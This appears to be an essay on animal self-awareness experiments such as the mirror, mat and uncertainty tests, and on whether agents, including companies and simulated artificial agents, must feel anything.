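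An animal can also understand something about mirrors without recognising itself. *Crabs can’t hide from an octopus with a mirror* (Bradford, 2026) reports that octopuses can locate an item from its reflection alone. Some of the wrasse dropped pieces of shrimp in front of the mirror and followed the reflections as they fell, which may show curiosity about how mirrors work. To pass the mark test, an animal must also connect what it sees in the mirror with its own body.

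Researchers disagree about how much passing the mirror test shows about self-awareness. A fish that scrapes its throat after looking in a mirror has to treat the throat in the image as the one it can scrape, just as a driver using a reversing camera has to treat the bumper on the screen as part of the car she is driving. By Anderson and Perlis's test, the fish has a self-representation, because it acts on itself whenever it acts on what the image shows. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science leaves open whether animals that pass the mirror test are also aware of themselves as subjects with a perspective on the world.

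Psychologists distinguish "public" self-awareness, of things others can observe, such as one's body and behaviour, from "private" self-awareness, of one's own mental states. *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* acknowledges that the mark test is inconclusive about private self-awareness. Discover's *Like Dolphins, This Tiny Reef Fish Sees and May Be Experimenting* reports the wrasse researchers' warning that passing the test does not automatically prove full self-awareness.

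### When the animal's own body is in the way

A test without mirrors comes closer to testing bodily agential self-awareness. In 2017 Rachel Dale and Joshua Plotnik tested 12 Asian elephants that had learned to pick up a stick and pass it to a person. Each elephant stood on a mat. In the test condition, a rope tied the stick to the mat, so the elephant had to step off the mat before it could hand over the stick. In the control condition, the stick was not attached. The elephants stepped off much more often when the stick was attached.

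In 2021, Rita Lenkei and colleagues gave 32 dogs a similar task, which was to pick up an object while standing on a small mat and give it to their owners. The dogs got off the mat more often and sooner when the object was attached to it than when the object was attached to the ground. So they were not just walking away from anything that would not move.

An animal could solve this problem by registering that its own weight is holding down the mat, which would mean treating its body as one heavy thing among others. But a dog that tugs at the object also makes the mat pull at its paws, and it might step off because that is unpleasant. Comparing this with what dogs do when somebody else jerks the mat would help tell these explanations apart. An animal's first attempt is the most informative, because over several attempts it could learn that stepping off works without any idea why.

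A dog could understand the problem without thinking about its own mind. It would have to connect where it is standing with the object it cannot lift. This is still more than the rat at the lever needed, because the solution depends on a fact about the dog's own body.

### Passing when unsure

David Smith and colleagues tested monkeys for introspective awareness by teaching them to sort visual patterns with a joystick. A correct answer earned a food pellet, and a wrong one led to a delay, which the monkeys hated. They could also choose "pass", which earned nothing but brought the next pattern without a delay. They often passed on difficult patterns, as if they knew they were unsure.

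But a monkey could do this by learning what each answer was worth. Suppose that a pellet is worth 1 to it, a delay −1 and a pass 0.2. If it answers a certain pattern correctly with probability p, answering is worth on average:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If a monkey gets an easy pattern right 95% of the time, answering is worth 0.9, so it should answer. If it gets a hard pattern right half the time, answering is worth 0, so it should pass. It should pass whenever its chance of being right is below 60%. A monkey that had learned these values would pass on hard patterns, without being aware of its own uncertainty.

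Later experiments count against this explanation. When the researchers gave pellets and delays only after a series of trials, the monkeys could not easily learn what each pattern was worth. Other monkeys had to remember images they had seen earlier, and an image on the screen does not show whether a monkey remembers it. Monkeys that had learned to decline trials in perception tests immediately did so in memory tests.

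DeGrazia concludes that the monkeys were probably monitoring their own minds. But like the macaques that touched "no stimulus", they might have been responding only to the strength of a signal. A faint memory might produce a weak signal, and a monkey could learn that in any kind of task, passing works best when signals are weak, without representing this as a fact about its own mind.

A dolphin given a similar test chose "pass" on difficult trials and hesitated before doing so. Rats failed to learn to pass in one such experiment and gave ambiguous results in another. DeGrazia takes the rats' failure as a sign that passing is cognitively demanding. If so, rats have goals but may be unable to monitor their own uncertainty. But the rats may have just found this task too hard.

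### What each test measures

The table compares the results. A dash means that none of these experiments tested the animal in that way.

| Animal | Stops working for devalued food | Touches or scrapes a mark seen in a mirror | Notices its body is an obstacle | Passes when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | yes | – | – | failed once, unclear once |
| Rhesus monkey | yes | usually not | – | yes |
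| Chimpanzee | – | yes | – | – |
| Asian elephant | – | some do | yes | – |
| Dog | – | usually not | yes | – |
| Bottlenose dolphin | – | yes | – | yes (one dolphin) |
| Cleaner wrasse | – | 6 of 9 in the 2025 study | – | – |
| Cricket | only tested with odours | – | – | – |

The animals cannot be ranked on a single scale of self-awareness. Dogs succeed at the mat test and rhesus monkeys choose the "pass" option when they are unsure, but both usually fail the mirror test. This makes sense if the tests measure different things. The mat test measures bodily agential self-awareness most directly. The mirror test also requires the animal to recognise what its body looks like from outside. The "pass" option is meant to test introspective awareness, and none of the tests measures narrative identity or social self-awareness.

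Laurenzi, Raffone and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals*, go further and divide the self into nine dimensions. These include bodily processes, emotions, relations with others, memory and self-recognition, and the ability to regulate one's own desires. Each comes in degrees, and none is necessary or sufficient for having a self. An ant might have the emotional dimension to some degree but no capacity for reflection, while an elephant might have several dimensions to a high degree.

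This approach fits the table better than a single scale does, but it is less plausible that no dimension depends on any other. It is hard to see, for example, how an animal with no experiences or memory could think of its life as a story. The approach also cannot be used to determine whether goals require self-awareness, because it counts emotions and basic bodily processes as parts of the self. By that definition, any animal that wants food has something of a self, whether or not it is aware of itself.

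### Why failure proves little

Gorillas failed the mirror test in many studies. The exception was Koko, who was raised by humans. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* discusses the explanation that gorillas normally avoid looking at one another's faces, so they don't look closely at their own reflections either. Koko had not learned this habit. Rhesus monkeys also avoid eye contact and may fail for the same reason.

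Even among great apes, elephants and magpies, only about 30% to 40% of individuals pass the mirror mark test. It would be strange to conclude that one magpie is self-aware and its nest-mate is not. Some animals may recognise themselves but fail because they don't care about the mark. Researchers put bibs on Adélie penguins, and the penguins sometimes seemed to examine themselves in a mirror but ignored the bibs. They may not have recognised themselves, or the bibs may not have bothered them.

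An animal that passes the devaluation test and fails the mirror test is not a clear case of agency without self-awareness. For the failure to be stronger evidence that the animal lacks self-awareness, we would need to know that it notices the mark, wants to inspect it and has the skills to do so, and that it fails only because it does not recognize itself.

The mat test could be adapted to show this. Suppose a rat wants food fixed to a mat that a stone is holding down. The rat pushes the stone off and pulls the food free. Next time there is no stone, but the rat is standing on the mat. It tugs repeatedly and never steps off, although it readily steps off mats for other reasons. If it also stopped tugging after learning to dislike the food in another setting, we would have good evidence that it was pursuing a goal and understood how weight could hold the mat down, but could not apply this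 to its own body.

That would be a clear case of agency without bodily agential self-awareness. The rat might still have pre-reflective self-awareness, if every experience includes it. No test of this kind could rule that out, because an animal with only pre-reflective self-awareness need not behave differently from one with no self-awareness.

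## Whether an organised point of view must be felt

A rat that kept tugging at its food while standing on the mat would show that an animal can pursue a goal without recognising its own body as the obstacle, but it would not show whether the rat felt frustrated. If an animal or a machine has a centre, a stake in what happens, a link between what it senses and what it does, and goals consistent enough to guide it, must there also be something it is like to be that animal or machine?

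Hurley held that a thing must be able to act on intentions to be conscious, which rules out plants, but she did not claim that this ability is enough for consciousness. She allowed that we might correctly describe a sophisticated robot as an agent even if it felt nothing.

### What people with blindsight cannot do

Hurley ties consciousness to agency partly because of blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage say they see nothing in part of their visual field. If an experimenter flashes a light there and asks them to point to it, those new to the task tend to protest that they can't. When the experimenter persuades them to guess, they are usually right, and surprised to hear it.

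These patients have information about the light, so Hurley asks what they cannot do with it. Suppose that pressing a lever whenever a light flashes earns a reward. Someone with normal sight can form the intention "if the light flashes, press", and then press because it flashed. A person with blindsight needs a signal, such as a tone, to tell them when to guess. Their intention is "when the tone sounds, guess", and the light affects only which guess they make, so it is never their reason for pressing. A tiger that could use the sight of a deer only in this way would need a separate signal to pounce, and would starve without one.

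Hurley says these patients lack "intentional access" to the information. Such access depends on whether someone can form the right intention, not on whether they can carry it out. A woman with a paralysed hand, for example, may see the light and still fail to press the lever.

Healthy people can also lack intentional access. When the word "red" flashes just before a red patch that masks it, people identify the patch's colour faster than when the word is "green", even though they do not notice the word. But they could not press a lever only when the word was "red". Animals seem to have the same limitation. In 1995, Moore and colleagues reported that monkeys with brain damage like that in blindsight could move their eyes to a light when given a cue, but not without the cue.

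An animal could have intentional access without representing itself. Its intention to press a lever if a light flashes is about the light and the lever, whereas the higher-order thoughts in Rosenthal's theory are about one's own seeing.

Information that can guide intentions in this way may still not be felt. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a case, "superblindsight", in which a patient learns to prompt himself. He presses the lever whenever the light flashes, without a tone to cue him, and still says he sees nothing. Real patients get used to guessing but still need the cue. Hurley thought that even if they learned to do without it, we could not infer that they had become conscious of the light. If she is right, intentional access is necessary for experience but not sufficient.

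Two things limit what blindsight can show. First, some researchers think people with blindsight see consciously but very poorly. Birch (2021), in *The hatching of consciousness*, attributed this view to Ian Phillips but thought most researchers still disagreed with it. Second, people with blindsight still have other experiences, so they are not examples of a subject who feels nothing. At most, they show that someone can use some information without feeling it.

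### What an unfeeling robot would lack

Hurley thought consciousness requires both intentional access and keeping track of how perception depends on action. She called the second perspectival self-consciousness when it is conscious. She considered a robot with both and asked what else it would need to feel anything.

Having general concepts would not settle whether a robot feels anything. If we can imagine an unfeeling robot that steers and acts on what it detects, we can just as easily imagine one that also reasons about any topic and says "I" in the right places. This matters for anyone who thinks self-awareness turns a mere agent into a subject of experience, because reflective self-awareness would make the robot's thinking more complicated but leave the same doubt about whether it felt anything.

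Hurley suggested that the missing ingredient for feeling might be life. A plant is alive but does not act on intentions, while a robot might act on intentions without being alive. A tiger is alive and acts on intentions, and Hurley found it very hard to take seriously the idea that such a creature might feel nothing.

The suggestion that life makes the difference describes our doubts more than it resolves them. People may find it easy to believe that tigers feel things because tigers have faces and flinch when hurt, as people do. Hurley also gave no account of what life is, so it is hard to say why it should matter. But the suggestion does explain how someone could reasonably be confident that a tiger feels things and unsure about a robot that behaved the same way.

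### Whether subjects and agents evolved together

In *Metazoa* (2020), Godfrey-Smith tries to make the connection less mysterious with an evolutionary story. According to Birch, Godfrey-Smith thinks philosophers have concentrated on the wrong examples. They imagine someone looking at a Rothko painting and ask how a brain could produce the colour as it appears to her. Godfrey-Smith would start instead from the ordinary experience of being present in a scene and taking in one's surroundings. The task is then to explain how some animals came to be subjects with a point of view.

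That seems much easier, because moving animals needed a model of the world that separated the effects of their own movements from other changes. An animal with such a model has an organised point of view. This subject is a whole animal that senses and acts, so it is much more substantial than Strawson's, which may last no longer than a single experience.

Birch suspects that this changes what has to be explained. Godfrey-Smith's example includes *feeling* present in a scene. A model that tracks the animal's location explains how the animal can register its place in the scene, but we can still ask why doing so should feel like anything.

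Birch gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. The worm sweeps its head from side to side, detects whether a smell is getting stronger or weaker, and steers accordingly. To do this, it has to take its own head movements into account, and a handful of neurons seem to be enough. It is easy to believe that this happens without feeling. An insect combines more senses in a more complex model, but Birch sees no intuitive reason why the extra complexity should bring feeling.

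Klein and Barron would say that the worm lacks a common way of comparing its possible actions. That may be a good reason to deny that the worm has a single point of view, but it does not explain why an animal that *can* compare its actions must feel something.

Godfrey-Smith also appeals to large-scale patterns of activity in the brain, such as rhythms in which many neurons fire together. Birch replies that the philosopher David Chalmers asked in the 1990s why such rhythms should give rise to experience, and that it makes no difference whether the rhythms are local or spread across the whole brain. *C. elegans* also has brain-wide patterns of activity, including some that change between sleep and waking.

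The last part of Godfrey-Smith's case is that feeling arose gradually. If so, there was never a generation in which parents that felt nothing had offspring that felt something, and some animals may be borderline cases. Birch thinks that anyone who believes experience is entirely physical probably has to accept this, but he cannot make sense of an animal that neither definitely feels nor definitely doesn't. Borderline cases would also have strange moral consequences. If lobsters were one, there might be no definite answer to whether we have a duty not to drop them into boiling water.

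If feeling developed gradually, there need not have been a moment when it began. But many things increased gradually as animals evolved, including memory, the number of senses and brain size. Gradual change therefore doesn't show that feeling depends on having a point of view rather than on one of these.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux assumes, based on the evidence about unconscious processing, that behaviour is under unconscious control until somebody proves otherwise. He treats people's own reports as the best evidence of experience. Godfrey-Smith, by contrast, suggests that processing which stays in the background in humans might be felt in other animals. Birch considers this a fair speculation, but does not know what evidence could support it.

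Birch doesn't think we must always rely on reports, though. They may be like judging a liquid's temperature by hand, as people had to before they had thermometers. Researchers could look for abilities and patterns of brain activity that accompany conscious perception in humans, such as learning to connect events separated by a gap in time. If these also appeared and disappeared together across many species, animals with the whole cluster would be good candidates for consciousness. We could then learn which agents feel something but, as Birch says, not why that cluster is linked to feeling.

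### Sensation before choice

Perhaps feeling and agency did not evolve together. Lacalli (2024), in *Mental causation*, describes how conscious sensations could exist in animals with no control over their own behaviour. Lacalli uses "agency" narrowly, for an individual's ability to step in and change what its reflexes would otherwise do, and distinguishes three ways in which sensations could affect behaviour:

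1. A sensation is a working part of a reflex. Natural selection can adjust the reflex over many generations, but the animal cannot.
2. Sensations adjust the animal's reflexes during its life, without the animal remembering any particular event.
3. The animal remembers particular events and uses them to choose between actions.

Only the third involves agency. Lacalli illustrates the second with a newly hatched bird that thrashes about in the nest. Some of its movements hurt, because it hits something hard or its nest-mates peck it, and the pain stops it from moving for a while. The brain connections behind those movements are therefore less active than others. A developing brain tends to remove the connections it uses least, so the painful movements become rarer and the bird learns to move more gently without choosing to.

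Human babies provide some circumstantial evidence that this is possible. Newborns show signs of consciousness before their memory systems have fully developed, so any sensations that refine their movements at that age may have to do so without memories of particular events.

Lacalli also describes a Yorkshire terrier, Tipper, who took about 80 attempts over four weeks to learn to tuck in her paws for a new harness. Simple conditioning could explain learning that slow. But after slipping twice on a polished floor, Tipper refused to cross it again, which suggests she remembered slipping. Lacalli offers Tipper as an illustration and says her behaviour cannot show how she learned.

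An editorial by Laurenzi, Raffone and Ehret (2025), in *Animal consciousness*, summarises Lacalli as suggesting that conscious experience may have come before full individual agency. Lacalli's own paper is more cautious. The first way makes sense only if consciousness depends directly on the brain's electromagnetic fields. The first two ways may both be purely hypothetical, and deliberate choice could have evolved before either.

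The example of the bird also assumes that the bird feels pain. An unfelt signal of damage could apparently stop its movements just as well. Lacalli acknowledges that feeling would matter here only if conscious and unconscious signals affected the removal of connections differently. So the example makes feeling without agency easier to imagine, but does not show that such feeling ever existed.

Even if a conscious being without agency existed, it would count against Hurley's claim that consciousness requires agency, not against the claim that every agent feels something. To test the second claim, we need something that acts but plausibly feels nothing.

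### Companies as agents

A company might have an organised point of view without feeling anything. It can notice that sales are falling, cut its prices and keep pursuing profit after its whole staff has changed. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, counts companies as intentional agents, following an account developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this account, a well-organised group can have beliefs and desires because it does what an agent with beliefs and desires does, although it is made of people and procedures instead of neurons.

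A company's beliefs can't always be those of most of the people who run it. List and Pettit are known for a voting puzzle that shows why. Suppose three directors agree that their firm should open a factory if and only if there is enough demand and the site is safe.

| | Is there enough demand? | Is the site safe? | Should the firm open the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Bob | yes | no | no |
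| Carl | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The firm can avoid the inconsistency by voting on the first two questions and deriving the third answer from the results. It will then open the factory, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. So a group that keeps its views consistent may have to hold a view that most of its members reject.

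List would not call a thermostat a choosing agent just because it responds to its surroundings, since a mechanical explanation of it works just as well. Companies do qualify, because economists successfully explain what they do by treating them as aiming at profit. List adds that something could meet this standard without experiencing anything. This is partly a matter of definition, as List prefers "thin" definitions that build in few assumptions. Some philosophers think that only conscious beings really have aims, and they could say that a company merely behaves as if it had them. But even they would have to admit that something can behave very much like an agent without feeling anything.

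In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2018), List argues tentatively that a company doesn't feel anything. He uses integrated information theory, which holds that the boundaries of a mind depend on how strongly its parts affect one another. The neurons in an employee's brain affect one another far more than employees do through emails and meetings, so on this theory the employees are conscious but the company is not.

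The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disagrees, arguing that if materialism is true, the United States as a whole is probably conscious. Pettit's position is less clear. In *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), Schwitzgebel reads him as accepting some mild form of group consciousness. *What it might be like to be a group agent* is a reply to List, and argues that a group could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious, although its experience would probably be very different from its members'.

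List's argument is only as strong as integrated information theory, which is controversial. But both List's argument and this reply depend on how closely a group's members are connected, not on whether the group has consistent goals. On this theory, a company might be more likely to be conscious if it reorganised so that its staff affected one another much more strongly, even if it pursued profit exactly as before.

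But a company is an imperfect test. It has goals and acts on them, but has no obvious centre from which things look near or far. It is also doubtful that a company has a stake of its own, because bankruptcy may be bad only for its owners, staff and customers. Someone could therefore accept that companies feel nothing and still think that anything with a complete point of view must feel something.

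### Artificial agents with a simple perspective

Pae (2026), in *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents*, describes a simulated agent that moves around a grid with three zones, where what it senses is noisier in some zones than in others. The agent gets no reward and learns only by trying to predict what it will sense next. After training, it spends nearly all its time in the least noisy zone. One part of its internal state changes quickly with what it senses. Another part, made up of 12 numbers, changes slowly and carries traces of the past. Pae calls this slow part the agent's perspective.

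Pae then swapped the noisiest and quietest zones every 40 steps. The slow state drifted one way after one kind of swap and back after the other. The randomness of the agent's choices differed little between the two kinds. Pae treats the slow state's dependence on history as a measurable sign of "perspective-like subjectivity", but says it is not full subjectivity. The lag is not very surprising, since the training penalised the slow state for changing quickly. A thermometer carried between a warm room and a cold one also lags.

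In Pae's *Same World, Differently Given* (2026), the slow state also affects how the agent encodes what it senses. *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents* (Pae, 2026) then adds a simple body, whose condition is a single number. This number tends to rise near the top of the grid and fall near the bottom, and moving lowers it slightly. What the agent senses is least noisy on the right, so the top right is the best place for both its body and its sensing. Pae trained three versions of the agent, with 30 runs of each.

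| Version | Time in the top-right zone | Trace of a past shock to the body |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 69.0% | 0.25 |
| no link from body to action | 38.4% | 0.19 |
| no link from body to slow state | 70.1% | 0.04 |

An agent wandering at random over the nine zones would spend about 11% of its time in the top-right zone. The last column measures how much the slow state still differed after a temporary drop in the body's condition had ended.

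All three versions learned to predict how each move would affect the body, but the second used these predictions much less when choosing where to go. So a bodily event can affect either an agent's perspective or its actions with little or no effect on the other. Pae does not claim that any of these agents is conscious. It is also unclear whether anything is at stake for them, because a delivery robot tracks its battery in the same way, and calling a number the condition of a body does not make a low number bad for the agent.

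Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* that an agent like theirs may plausibly feel something. The agent has three needs that it must meet to "survive" in a simulated world. It can't observe its own condition directly, so it has to infer which need is most pressing and how likely each plan is to meet it.

Solms and colleagues start with an animal in a burning building. Its usual breathing no longer gives it enough oxygen, so it must try something new and register whether things are getting better or worse. They say this registering has three features. It is subjective, because suffocating is bad for the animal and not for the universe. It is qualitative, because the animal can't add 8 out of 10 for overheating to 8 out of 10 for suffocation and treat the sum as 16 out of 20 for need in general, or it might escape the heat and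 still suffocate. It is also selective, because the most urgent need takes priority. They conclude that a state with all three features *is* a feeling.

But a car's dashboard also displays fuel and engine temperature separately, and lights up a warning when one of them needs attention. Solms and colleagues can reply that the car has no needs of its own and doesn't choose what to do while unsure of its own condition. Those differences are real, but they concern having needs and acting on them. The argument gives good reasons for an animal to keep its needs separate and rank them, but doesn't show that it must feel them.

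Zebrafish return to a place where they received cocaine, although it does not nourish them, and many scientists take this as evidence that the fish liked how the drug felt. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would likewise return to a place where it had received false signals that it was meeting a need. They accept that this would not prove the agent felt anything, because an unfeeling agent with a faulty sensor could do the same. They think the way the agent works is better evidence than its behaviour. But two people could agree completely about how the agent works and still disagree about whether it feels anything.
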